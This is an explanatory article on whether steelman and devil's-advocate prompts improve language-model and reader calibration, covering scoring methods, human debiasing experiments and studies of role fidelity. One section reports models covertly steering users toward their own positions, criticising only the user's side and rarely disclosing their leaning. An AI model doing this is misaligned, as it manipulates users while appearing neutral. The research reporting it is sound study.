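# Do steelmanning and devil's-advocate prompts improve or degrade calibration?

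## The prompts and how calibration is measured

Steelmanning means stating a view in the strongest form that its honest defenders would recognise, whether or not the speaker shares it. A devil's advocate argues against the position that a person or group currently holds, to expose its weak points before anyone acts on it. People now ask large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to do both, often hoping that a good case for the other side will leave them less sure of a wrong answer. Calibration is the agreement between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Too little confidence is also poor calibration, so a prompt that makes everyone less sure doesn't necessarily help.

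### One question, four prompts

Take the claim that the Sahara is the largest desert in the world, a sample item from Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The claim is false. Geographers define a desert by how little rain or snow falls on it, and by that definition Antarctica is larger. A user can put the matter to a model in at least four ways:

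- A plain question: "Is the Sahara the largest desert in the world? Answer, and give the probability that your answer is right."
- A steelman prompt: "Give the strongest good-faith case that the Sahara is the largest desert in the world." The user names a view and wants the best argument for it.
- A devil's-advocate prompt: "You answered no. Argue against that answer." The target is whatever the user, the group or the model currently holds.
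- A two-sided prompt: "Give the case for and the case against, then answer and state a probability."

Here the steelman prompt and the devil's-advocate prompt call for the same text because the model's first answer was no. The two prompts differ when the target is someone else's view. If the user's answer is the Sahara, a devil's advocate has to argue for Antarctica. Unlike the two-sided prompt, both prompts give the model an assigned side, meaning a position it must defend whether or not it would choose it.

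The wording of these prompts varies a lot. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied whether AI coding agents can predict if a software fix will work. Their ordinary prompt asked the reviewing agent how likely the fix was to be correct, while their devil's-advocate prompt told it to look for edge cases, failure modes and gaps.

### The model's number and the reader's belief

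Both the probability that the model states and the belief that a reader holds after reading its response can be well or badly calibrated, and a prompt can improve one while worsening the other.

Suppose a model is asked whether the Sahara is the world's largest desert. It answers no with 95% confidence, but on questions of this kind it is right about 85% of the time. If writing the case for the Sahara lowers its stated confidence to 85%, its calibration has improved. But a reader who had no opinion and sees only that case may end up 80% sure that the Sahara is the largest. The case describes nine million square kilometres of sand and rock, larger than any other hot desert. Every statement in it can be true, but it omits Antarctica because the prompt asked only for the case for the Sahara. Conversely, a two-sided prompt may leave the model's stated confidence at 95% while the reader learns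 about Antarctica and moves toward the correct answer.

Experiments with ordinary explanations show that readers can be much worse than the model itself at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which the participants never saw. Given one right and one wrong answer, the internal probability was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. The participants' estimates were higher for the right one about 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Longer explanations made participants more confident but no better at spotting errors, which matters here because steelmanning and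 devil's-advocate prompts are meant to produce more argument.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, had people answer reasoning questions and then revise after seeing a model's answer. Accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but confidence rose by more, so calibration got worse. Participants started about 4 points overconfident. Seeing the model's answer added 4.2 points to that, and seeing the answer with the model's stated confidence added 7.6. Both experiments used models that are now old, so the effect sizes may have changed.

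### Brier score and expected calibration error

Most of the evidence on prompts concerns verbalized confidence, a probability that the model writes in words or numbers. Any user can ask for this. Confidence can also be measured from token probabilities, which the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, but companies often withhold these from users.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six open-weight models the same answers twice, once as the model's own reply and once as the user's suggestion. The models' stated confidence averaged 18 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as their own. An experimenter who asks for confidence in "your answer" before a devil's-advocate prompt and in "this answer" afterwards may therefore mistake an effect of the changed wording for an effect of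 the prompt.

Once the numbers are in, two scores are standard. Let $p_i$ be the stated probability that answer $i$ is right, and let $y_i$ be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. For $n$ answers the Brier score is the mean squared difference:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, zero is perfect, and stating 50% confidence every time gives exactly 0.25. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a test of stated confidence in 15 models, uses the Brier score as its main measure because it rewards honesty. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right, the expected score for stating $p$ is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. This is smallest when $p = q$, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse.

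Expected calibration error, or ECE, works on groups. The researcher sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $b$ by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

ECE depends on where the bin boundaries are set. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten bins, while Michael and colleagues added an eleventh for answers given with 100% confidence, so small differences in ECE between studies mean little. ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so researchers subtract accuracy from mean confidence. A positive difference indicates overconfidence.

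### Ten answers worked by hand

Suppose a model gives ten answers, five at 90% confidence and five at 80%. Three of the answers at 90% are right, as are two of those at 80%. The table gives the model's original confidence, followed by two changes a prompt might cause. The first lowers confidence by 0.3 on every answer, and the second lowers it by 0.6 on only the wrong answers. Both reduce average confidence to 0.55.

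| | Original | Every answer lowered by 0.3 | Only wrong answers lowered, by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 1–3 (right) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Answers 4–5 (wrong) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Answers 6–7 (right) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Answers 8–10 (wrong) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| ECE | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Brier score | 0.365 | 0.245 | 0.041 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

In the original column, the 90% group is right 60% of the time, a gap of 0.3, and the 80% group is right 40% of the time, a gap of 0.4. Each group holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35. After the blanket cut, the first gap is zero and the second is 0.1, so the ECE falls to 0.05. This improvement doesn't help a user decide which answers to check, because the same five answers still have the highest confidence and the same two of them are wrong.

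The blanket cut did not improve discrimination, which is how well the confidence numbers separate right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. The AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs. In the original column, the right answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs, equal confidence in 12 and lower confidence in 4, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60. Subtracting the same amount from every confidence number does not change their order, so the AUROC is still 0.60 after the cut.

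The last column shows a limitation of ECE. Confidence there separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, yet the ECE is 0.19, nearly four times as bad as after the blanket cut. The Brier score, which depends on both calibration and discrimination, more sensibly ranks the last column above the blanket cut.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model that assigns 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time has perfect calibration but no discrimination. To show the effect of weak discrimination, they simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, about what published studies of factual questions find. Cutting its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers also meant withholding 52% of the correct ones.

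Blanket cuts in confidence also occur in real data. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes correction methods that lowered ECE by reducing confidence across all questions, without making the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Prompts can shift confidence in this way too. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found that models stated lower confidence when told to answer as a layman than when told to answer as an expert, although accuracy was similar. Kaddour and colleagues' test for any prompt that lowers confidence is to compare the drop on right answers with the drop on wrong ones. A larger drop on the wrong answers means that the prompt has added some information, while equal drops mean that it has only shifted confidence.

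A fall in ECE can also mislead when a study reports it for only one kind of confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports conversations in which a user tried to persuade a model. Afterwards, the ECE of the model's verbalized confidence had fallen from 0.50 to 0.38, but the ECE of its token-based confidence on the same transcript had risen from 0.23 to 0.41. Even the fall in verbalized ECE was not a sign of better calibration, since stated confidence was about 0.3 below accuracy both before and after.

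### Where models start from

The best general picture of current models' calibration comes from Michael and colleagues, who registered their analysis plan in advance and tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, a gap of 9 points. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on the easiest ones, a pattern that psychologists also find in people and call the hard-easy effect.

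Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that varies difficulty while keeping everything else the same. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses the age at which they will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability. For the one-year margin, which is the hardest, the models' stated confidence was 34.2% and the true figure was 9.6%. For the twenty-year margin, stated confidence was 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%. Some models had evidently memorised the tables, but the pattern persisted among responses that showed no trace of this. The pattern is probably a statistical effect, because stated confidence is noisy and changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, which makes it too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

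Whether a question is hard depends on the model. On logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test, Llama 3.1 70B stated about 90% confidence and got 38% right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stated 98% and got 97% right. On reading questions from the SAT, the college admission test, OpenAI's o3 stated 76% confidence and got 98% right. Models that reason at length before answering also did better on LifeEval, where their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability, compared with 0.48 for the other models.

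All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer models are still overconfident when the tasks are hard enough. Kaddour and colleagues found that coding agents reviewing finished fixes predicted success rates of 61% to 77%, when the true rates were 22% to 35%. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its mean estimate for the 87 conjectures that remained after checking was 62%, but it settled only nine (10%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than a constant estimate of 50% would have scored. Part of the gap between the estimates and the results comes from the design, because choosing problems with high estimates tends to select overestimates. The estimates were still useful for deciding which conjectures to try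 first, with an AUROC of 0.714.

On Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, which ranks models on 2,500 expert-level questions, the top entry in late 2026 had 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39 points. The runner-up had 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20 points, so a more accurate model is not necessarily better calibrated. These figures are not ECEs, because the leaderboard squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them.

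*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of models from six labs, reports that the models routinely stated 90% to 100% confidence and were right far less often than that. This is better evidence of miscalibration than the audit's other finding, that the models stated more than 80% confidence in 120 of 167 wrong answers. A perfectly calibrated model that always states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time would also make all its mistakes at high confidence.

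Not every model is overconfident. In ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, so telling it to doubt itself more on questions like those would have made its calibration worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by contrast, did worse than it would have by guessing at random and reporting chance-level confidence.

The same holds within a single model as the questions change. Suppose a prompt only subtracts ten points from every stated probability. It would reduce the models' overconfidence on the hardest LifeEval questions from about 25 points to 15, but increase their underconfidence on the easiest from about 12 points to 22. An experimenter who tested it only on hard questions would report that it improves calibration, and one who tested it only on easy questions would report the opposite. To help across the range, a prompt has to lower confidence where the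 model is likely to be wrong and maintain or even raise it where the model is right.

Whether steelman, devil's-advocate and two-sided prompts can do that depends on several smaller questions. Does considering the opposite improve calibration in people, as psychologists were testing long before chatbots existed? What does a model write when it is assigned a side, and does the text include evidence that a plain answer would have missed? How does the model's stated confidence change after it weighs alternatives and counter-arguments, and after it argues for only one side? How much does a one-sided case change a reader's beliefs? Do readers judge better in debate, where two AI advocates argue opposite answers before a judge, than in consultancy, where the judge hears only one? Does it matter whether that judge is a person or another model?

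## Research on people: considering the opposite and devil's advocacy

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, measured how arguing against one's own answers affects calibration. They suspected that people are overconfident because they look for evidence that supports their chosen answer and neglect evidence against it. If so, having people write down the neglected evidence should bring their confidence closer to their accuracy.

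### Writing reasons against one's own answer

In the first experiment, 68 volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions they chose an answer and gave the probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For another ten they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer and rated the strength of each reason. This took about three minutes a question.

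Overconfidence fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. More of that came from a rise in accuracy (4 points) than from a fall in confidence (2.3 points), although only the fall in confidence was statistically significant. The Brier score improved from 0.246, barely better than always saying 50%, to 0.209. Koriat and colleagues split the score into three parts. With $c$ as the proportion of right answers:

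$$\text{Brier} = c(1-c) + \text{calibration} - \text{resolution}$$

The calibration term, which is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, clearly improved, falling from 0.022 to 0.005. Resolution, a form of discrimination, measures how much accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. It doubled from 0.009 to 0.018, but that change was not statistically significant, so the experiment is only weak evidence that listing reasons helps people tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

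In the second experiment, two hundred volunteers chose an answer, wrote their reasons and then stated their confidence. One group wrote a reason supporting their choice, another wrote a reason against it, and a third wrote one of each. The table compares each group's results with the same group's results on ordinary questions, and lists the first experiment at the top.

| Reasons written | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration term |
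|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons, for and against both answers | 62.9% → 66.9% | 72.0% → 69.7% | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| One supporting the choice | 62.4% → 62.2% | 72.2% → 71.6% | 0.020 → 0.018 |
| One against the choice | 63.8% → 65.3% | 71.3% → 70.4% | 0.015 → 0.009 |
| One of each | 64.5% → 64.6% | 71.2% → 70.3% | 0.012 → 0.006 |

Koriat and colleagues concluded that calibration improved only when people wrote a reason against their chosen answer. Writing a supporting reason made almost no difference, presumably because people had already thought of one. Since writing a supporting reason also takes effort, extra effort is unlikely to explain the improvement.

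The conclusion about writing one reason of each kind is less certain. The calibration term fell by 0.006 both in that group and in the group that wrote only a reason against, but only the second fall was statistically significant. Another 44 people, who wrote one reason for each answer before choosing, did not improve. Koriat and colleagues noticed that when people wrote both kinds, the contrary reason often just qualified the supporting one. A two-sided prompt could fail in the same way if the case against only lists caveats to the case for.

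In their first experiment, people's confidence on a question correlated 0.56 with the total strength of the reasons they gave for their chosen answer, and 0.00 with the strength of the reasons against it. So having to look for contrary reasons lowered confidence in general, but no more on questions where people had found strong ones. This looks more like the blanket cut in the worked example above than a cut aimed at wrong answers.

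In *Categorical Confidence*, Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein raised the related worry that the few remedies for overconfidence that had worked might simply have hinted to people that they should change their probabilities, without giving them a better sense of what they knew. Telling people to write down why they might be wrong is a fairly obvious hint of this kind.

Some evidence suggests that hints are not the whole explanation. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, studied people's tendency to accept new evidence on a social issue when it fits their existing view, and to test an impression of someone's personality in ways that favour it. In two experiments with 150 participants in total, the researchers either told people to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more prominent. They told others to be as fair and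 unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite reduced bias more in both experiments, even though the plea for fairness made the experimenters' wishes more obvious. However, the experiments did not score probabilities against outcomes.

The technique also reduces anchoring, in which a number someone has just seen (the anchor) pulls their estimate toward it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that experts were less affected by an anchor after listing arguments against it. They argue that an anchor brings to mind knowledge consistent with it, and that looking for objections brings inconsistent knowledge to mind as well.

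### Guessing twice and averaging

If considering the opposite brings out neglected knowledge, it should improve estimates as well as confidence. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, had 101 students at the University of Basel estimate the dates of 40 historical events. Half of them then worked through four steps for each event: assume the first estimate is wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a second estimate. The other half just estimated again. Herzog and Hertwig then averaged each person's two estimates.

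Averaging helps when the errors partly cancel, and the second estimate does not have to be very good for that. Suppose the first estimate is too high by $e$ and the second is off by $d$, which is negative if it is too low. The average is off by $(e+d)/2$, and it beats the first estimate whenever

$$-3e < d < e$$

If an event happened in 1800 and the first guess is 1820, any second guess between 1740 and 1820 makes the average more accurate than the first guess. A second guess of 1750 is much worse than 1820 on its own, but the average of the two is 1785, which is 15 years out.

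By Herzog and Hertwig's measure, averaging a student's two estimates reduced error by 4.1 percentage points for students who considered why they might be wrong and by 0.3 points for those who only guessed again. Averaging with another student's estimate would have reduced it by 7.1 points. The two estimates fell on opposite sides of the true date in 13.6% of cases in the first group and 7.9% in the second.

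This often-cited result depends on how one measures the gain. White and Antonakis (2013) reanalysed the same data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*. In the group that simply guessed again, 20% of second guesses were identical to the first, compared with under 1% in the other group. Averaging two identical guesses produces a gain of zero. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median gain, which was zero for 29 of the 51 students who simply guessed again. White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging, and found that it fell by 5.1 years in both groups.

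Herzog and Hertwig (2013) replied in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accepting that the advantage depends on the measure. They defended their own measure, arguing that people are reluctant to change an estimate and that the instruction is partly meant to overcome this reluctance. That is a reasonable defence of the instruction as a way to get a different second guess, but it doesn't show that thinking of reasons makes the second guess more informative, which is what matters for a devil's-advocate prompt.

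One of the four steps, asking whether the first guess was too high or too low, may do harm. Gaertig and Simmons (2021), in *The Psychology of Second Guesses*, ran nine preregistered studies with 8,465 participants, most of whom estimated things like the percentage of survey respondents who prefer politics to sports. Some participants had to answer the too-high-or-too-low question before making their second guess. This made them more likely to follow a low guess with an even lower one, or a high guess with an even higher one. For most questions, where the true answer was not extreme, the extra step reduced the benefit of averaging the two guesses and sometimes reversed it. It helped where the true answer was extreme.

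Taking another person's point of view has worked better. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig mention gains when people forecast a Swiss election first from their own perspective and then from that of a dissimilar person. *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates* reports five preregistered experiments with 6,425 adults in the United States and Britain. People made one estimate of their own, then a second as someone they often disagree with would make it. Combining the two gave more accurate results than combining the first with an ordinary second guess, or with one made from the perspective of someone they usually agree with. This is the closest of these exercises to steelmanning, since the person has to work out what an opponent would honestly think.

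### Assigned and sincere dissent

In the experiments so far, people came up with the contrary reasons themselves. A devil's advocate supplies such reasons to someone else, as happens when a person reads a counter-argument written by a model.

According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people without one. That comparison doesn't show whether an assigned critic improves judgment as much as someone who actually disagrees.

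Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist, tested this in two studies, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal-injury case. The other members' messages were all scripted. Each participant favoured a low award and saw one other member argue for a high one. The arguments were identical, but some participants believed this was the member's real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate. Participants who faced the sincere dissenter then thought about both sides in a balanced way, while those who faced the devil's advocate produced more thoughts defending their original position.

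*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether the critic's real opinion was the problem. Groups discussed a management issue, again with a scripted critic, and participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. In three versions the critic was assigned to play devil's advocate, and the critic's real opinion was unknown, known to be the opposite of the assigned one, or known to be the same. In the fourth, the critic simply disagreed. The sincere dissenter led to more and better solutions than any of the devil's advocates, including the one known to believe the assigned argument. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ from one another. Nemeth's account in *Spirituality & Health* suggests that people engage differently with a devil's advocate's argument because there is no point in trying to persuade someone who is playing a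 part.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found something similar in a study of 201 employees and managers. Groups of three tended to look for information that supported the option they already favoured. Real disagreement among the members did more to prevent this than appointing a devil's advocate.

These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because an assigned critic can be better than none and still be worse than a sincere one. But balanced thoughts, numerous solutions and a wider search for information are not calibration, since someone can consider both sides evenly and still end up with the wrong probability. Nemeth's experiments do establish that the same words can have different effects depending on whether the reader thinks someone assigned them, and a person who types a devil's-advocate prompt knows that the criticism was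 assigned.

### When ten reasons are worse than two

Asking people for more counter-reasons can increase their bias. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as having been predictable once the outcome is known. Participants listed either two or ten ways an event might have turned out differently. Those who listed two showed no significant hindsight bias, but those who listed ten found the task difficult, and their bias increased.

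The likely explanation is that people treat difficulty as evidence. If they struggle to think of a tenth alternative, they infer that there probably weren't many ways for things to have gone differently. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) describe an earlier experiment in which people who struggled to recall twelve occasions when they had been assertive concluded that they were not very assertive. Sanna and Schwarz argue that thinking of three ways to fail has about the same effect as thinking of twelve ways to succeed.

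Two further results support this explanation. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, participants listed 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election might have ended differently. Listing 12 increased the bias, except when participants blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, contracting the brow muscles, which people associate with effort, while considering other outcomes also made the known outcome seem more likely. The feeling of effort can therefore affect hindsight bias separately from the alternatives people think of.

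Koriat and colleagues' volunteers wrote only about three reasons per question, which were probably few enough to produce easily. Their second experiment fits the difficulty account less well. People asked for a single reason against their answer found even that hard to produce, and 11 of the 66 wrote only or mostly supporting reasons instead. On the difficulty account, this might have made them more confident, yet their calibration improved. Perhaps one good reason, once found, outweighs the difficulty of finding it, or perhaps hindsight works differently from confidence in one's own answers, but these experiments don't settle the question.

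### Retrieval and difficulty in a model

Considering the opposite could also help a language model retrieve knowledge it had neglected. A model's first answer uses only some of the relevant information from its training, and once a counter-reason is in the text, it can affect what the model writes next. Hills (2025), in *Could you be wrong*, draws on these human experiments to justify asking models that question. The benefit should depend on whether the counter-reason is true and whether the model had overlooked it, since repeating a caveat from the first answer would add little.

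The feeling of difficulty is much less likely to carry over to models. A model can write the tenth counter-reason as fluently as the first, even when it has run out of good ones. This removes the cause of the human backfire, but it also removes a signal that is sometimes useful. A geographer who tried to find ten good reasons why the Sahara is larger than Antarctica would soon get stuck, and would be right to take that as a sign that it isn't. A model could produce all ten. If it then counted them as evidence, it would have too much doubt about a correct answer, which is the opposite of the human error. A person reading the list would miss the warning too, because they didn't have to search for the reasons.

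The hint that Fischhoff and colleagues worried about could easily affect models too. A request to argue against an answer suggests that the answer is wrong, so a model may lower its stated confidence whatever the arguments turn out to be. Koriat and colleagues' supporting-reason group controlled for effort but not for this hint. To separate the effect of the hint from that of the arguments, an experimenter could compare strong counter-reasons with weak or irrelevant ones under the same instruction, and check whether the model's confidence falls by the same amount.

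## What a model writes when told to argue a side

Nemeth's devil's advocates worked from a script, so participants always read the case the experimenters had assigned. A language model has to write its own case, and it may hedge, refuse or drift back to the side it would otherwise choose. Two studies from 2026 measured role fidelity, which is how consistently a model's text keeps to the assigned side, and got nearly opposite results. A model that argues equally well for true and false claims gives the reader no sign of which are true, even though high fidelity seems to be what the user of a steelman prompt wants.

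### Six models arguing both sides

Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, put 220 contested questions to six models: GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Ministral 14B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen3.8-27B. There were 50 questions each on public policy, moral dilemmas, social conventions and software engineering, and 20 on how far to trust AI. The questions, none of which has a correct answer, include whether governments should cancel student debt and whether it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay.

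Each question came with two opposing one-sentence views. The researchers used four kinds of prompt, each in a fresh conversation:

- Forced choice: the model has to come down on one side. The study treats this answer as the model's own position.
- Advocacy: the user asks for the strongest good-faith argument for one of the views, which makes this a steelman prompt.
- Hypothetical: the user says that someone has asked them the question, leans toward one view and wants help thinking it through.
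- Advice: the user again leans toward one view and wants help, but now faces the decision personally.

Apart from the forced choice, the researchers ran every prompt once for each view and sampled three responses each time. Two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how strongly each response supported one view or the other, from −4 to +4. A positive score means support for the side that the model had picked in the forced choice. Let $s_{\text{own}}$ be the score when the user's prompt names that side, and $s_{\text{other}}$ the score when it names the opposite side. The study's two measures are

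$$m = \frac{s_{\text{own}} + s_{\text{other}}}{2} \qquad\qquad d = \frac{s_{\text{own}} - s_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

Own influence, $m$, is how far the responses lean toward the model's position, whichever side the user names. Ask influence, $d$, is how far they follow the user. A model that argues at +4 when asked for its own side and at −4 when asked for the opposite side has $m = 0$ and $d = 4$. When users wanted help thinking about student debt, Grok 4.6 rejected cancellation at +4 whether they leaned for or against it, which gives $m = 4$ and $d = 0$.

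With the advocacy prompt, $d$ averaged 3.87 and $m$ was close to zero. All six models argued for whichever side the user named, and in 99% of responses they stated the view as their own.

The advocacy prompt required the model to write in the first person, as someone who genuinely holds the view, so the 99% shows only that the model followed instructions. An "I believe" in such a text is not evidence of which side the model would pick. The two judges were instructed to ignore argument quality and factual correctness, so a $d$ of 3.87 means that the models argued in the requested direction with almost no hedging. It doesn't show that the two cases were equally good, although Pradhan and colleagues describe the models as arguing either side "at full strength".

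*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) examined argument quality, with mixed results. Four older models argued both sides of 145 moral and opinion questions before an AI judge. All four won more often when defending the side they had picked beforehand. Yet when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those written against the model's own side as clearer and more relevant. The wins may partly reflect the judge's own leanings, because it chose the same side in 78% to 86% of repeated trials on a question, regardless of who was arguing. Without human judges, the study can't show whether a model's two cases are equally good, but it gives little reason to think that models write half-hearted arguments against their own side.

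### Leanings that return in advice

When users wanted help with a decision, every model in Pradhan and colleagues' study followed the user's view less closely and leaned more toward its own position, though the size of the change varied by model. On public policy in the hypothetical framing, Ministral, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Terra still mostly backed the user's view, with $d$, the weight of that view, between 2.75 and 3.04. Grok's own position, whose weight is $m$, counted for about as much as the user's ($m = 1.52$, $d = 1.41$), while Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse reached no verdict in nearly nine out of ten responses. The models' own positions had more than four times as strong an effect on moral dilemmas as on policy. When the decision was the user's own, $d$ fell by another half a point on average and $m$ stayed about the same.

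The models rarely disclosed these leanings. They stated a view as their own in 8% of hypothetical responses and 15% of advice responses. They criticised only the user's side in 46% of responses when the user disagreed with the model's position, but in 16% when the user agreed. Of the hypothetical responses that criticised only the user's side, 85% never mentioned that the model had a view.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 5 had chosen a single repository over several for a small team's code. It told two users, one who leaned toward several repositories and one who leaned toward a single repository, that it would pressure-test their view. Both responses favoured the single repository, by +2.5 and +2.0 respectively.

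The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on the three open-weight models to tell whether the view in the prompt matched the model's own pick. On policy questions the probe was right 88% of the time for Ministral, against a baseline of 53%, even though Ministral's advice followed users closely. Pushing the activations away from the model's position reversed the hypothetical responses of Qwen and Ministral but left advocacy almost unchanged. So a model that writes a steelman still represents which side it would pick, but this has almost no effect on which side the text supports.

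### Tests that compare the two cases

AI companies run a similar check with paired prompts, which make matching requests from opposing political sides. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's aim for Claude to give the best case for most viewpoints, in terms their supporters would recognise. Its test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses in each pair had similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and two Claude models were even-handed on 94% to 97% of pairs, GPT-5 on 89% and Llama 4 Maverick on 66%.

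Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own responses along with the others. GPT-5's grades matched Sonnet 4.5's 92% of the time, but matching grades can still be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response had not engaged with the request at all.

Stricter graders find more asymmetry. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a judge look for 38 rhetorical techniques, such as adding caveats to only one side. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's test but 38% on this one, where the leading models ranged from 25% to 47%. Part of the difference is probably that Anthropic's pairs approach one topic from two directions, whereas Phan and colleagues compared how models treat counterparts such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. Such counterparts differ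 in fact as well as in politics, so an accurate writer wouldn't treat them identically.

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to steelmanning both sides. It had 11 models write the case for and the case against positions on 14 topics in 16 languages. Its judge rated 14.5% of 12,318 pairs lopsided. The share was between 25% and 40% for gender, immigration and climate change, and below 18% for every other topic. Lopsided pairs favoured the case for the position 11.5 times as often as the case against. Models also hedged more when writing the case against, and refused to write it 2.86 times as often as the case for, although three models produced most of those refusals. The overall rate depends on the judge, since the most lenient of three rated only about 3% of pairs lopsided, but all three identified the same problem topics and found that lopsided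 pairs more often favoured the case for the position.

On most topics, then, current models can write a case for each side that another model rates about equally good. None of these tests checks whether the claims in those cases are true.

### A charitable role that failed

*When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) found much lower role fidelity. It used TRUST, a system in which three models, called advocates, assess a political statement from a critical, a balanced and a charitable standpoint. The 30 English statements included claims that the death penalty deters violent crime and that electric vehicles are already carbon-neutral over their lifecycle. Gemini 2.5 Flash fact-checked each statement five times, and Mistral Large combined the results into one report. Each advocate received this report with its instructions. Mistral Large then read each advocate's text and classified the role it reflected.

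The baseline prompt told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to be charitable, but the classifier labelled only 15 of its 150 texts (10%) charitable, with 69 critical and 66 balanced. Dietrich then revised the prompt, telling the model to look for a valid core or an understandable intention even when the fact-check contradicted the statement. The charitable share rose to 39%, but the failures were concentrated among statements the model had rated as factually weak.

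The table shows how often the texts kept the assigned role, grouped by the advocate's own rating of the statement's factual quality. A rating of −1 means selectively distorted, and +1 means largely plausible.

| Advocate's factual rating | Claude Sonnet 4.6, charitable role (revised prompt) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, critical role |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | no texts | 100% of 22 |
| −1 | 0% of 71 | 78% of 72 |
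| 0 | 51% of 35 | 0% of 2 |
| +1 | 100% of 40 | 0% of 32 |
| +2 | 100% of 4 | 0% of 22 |

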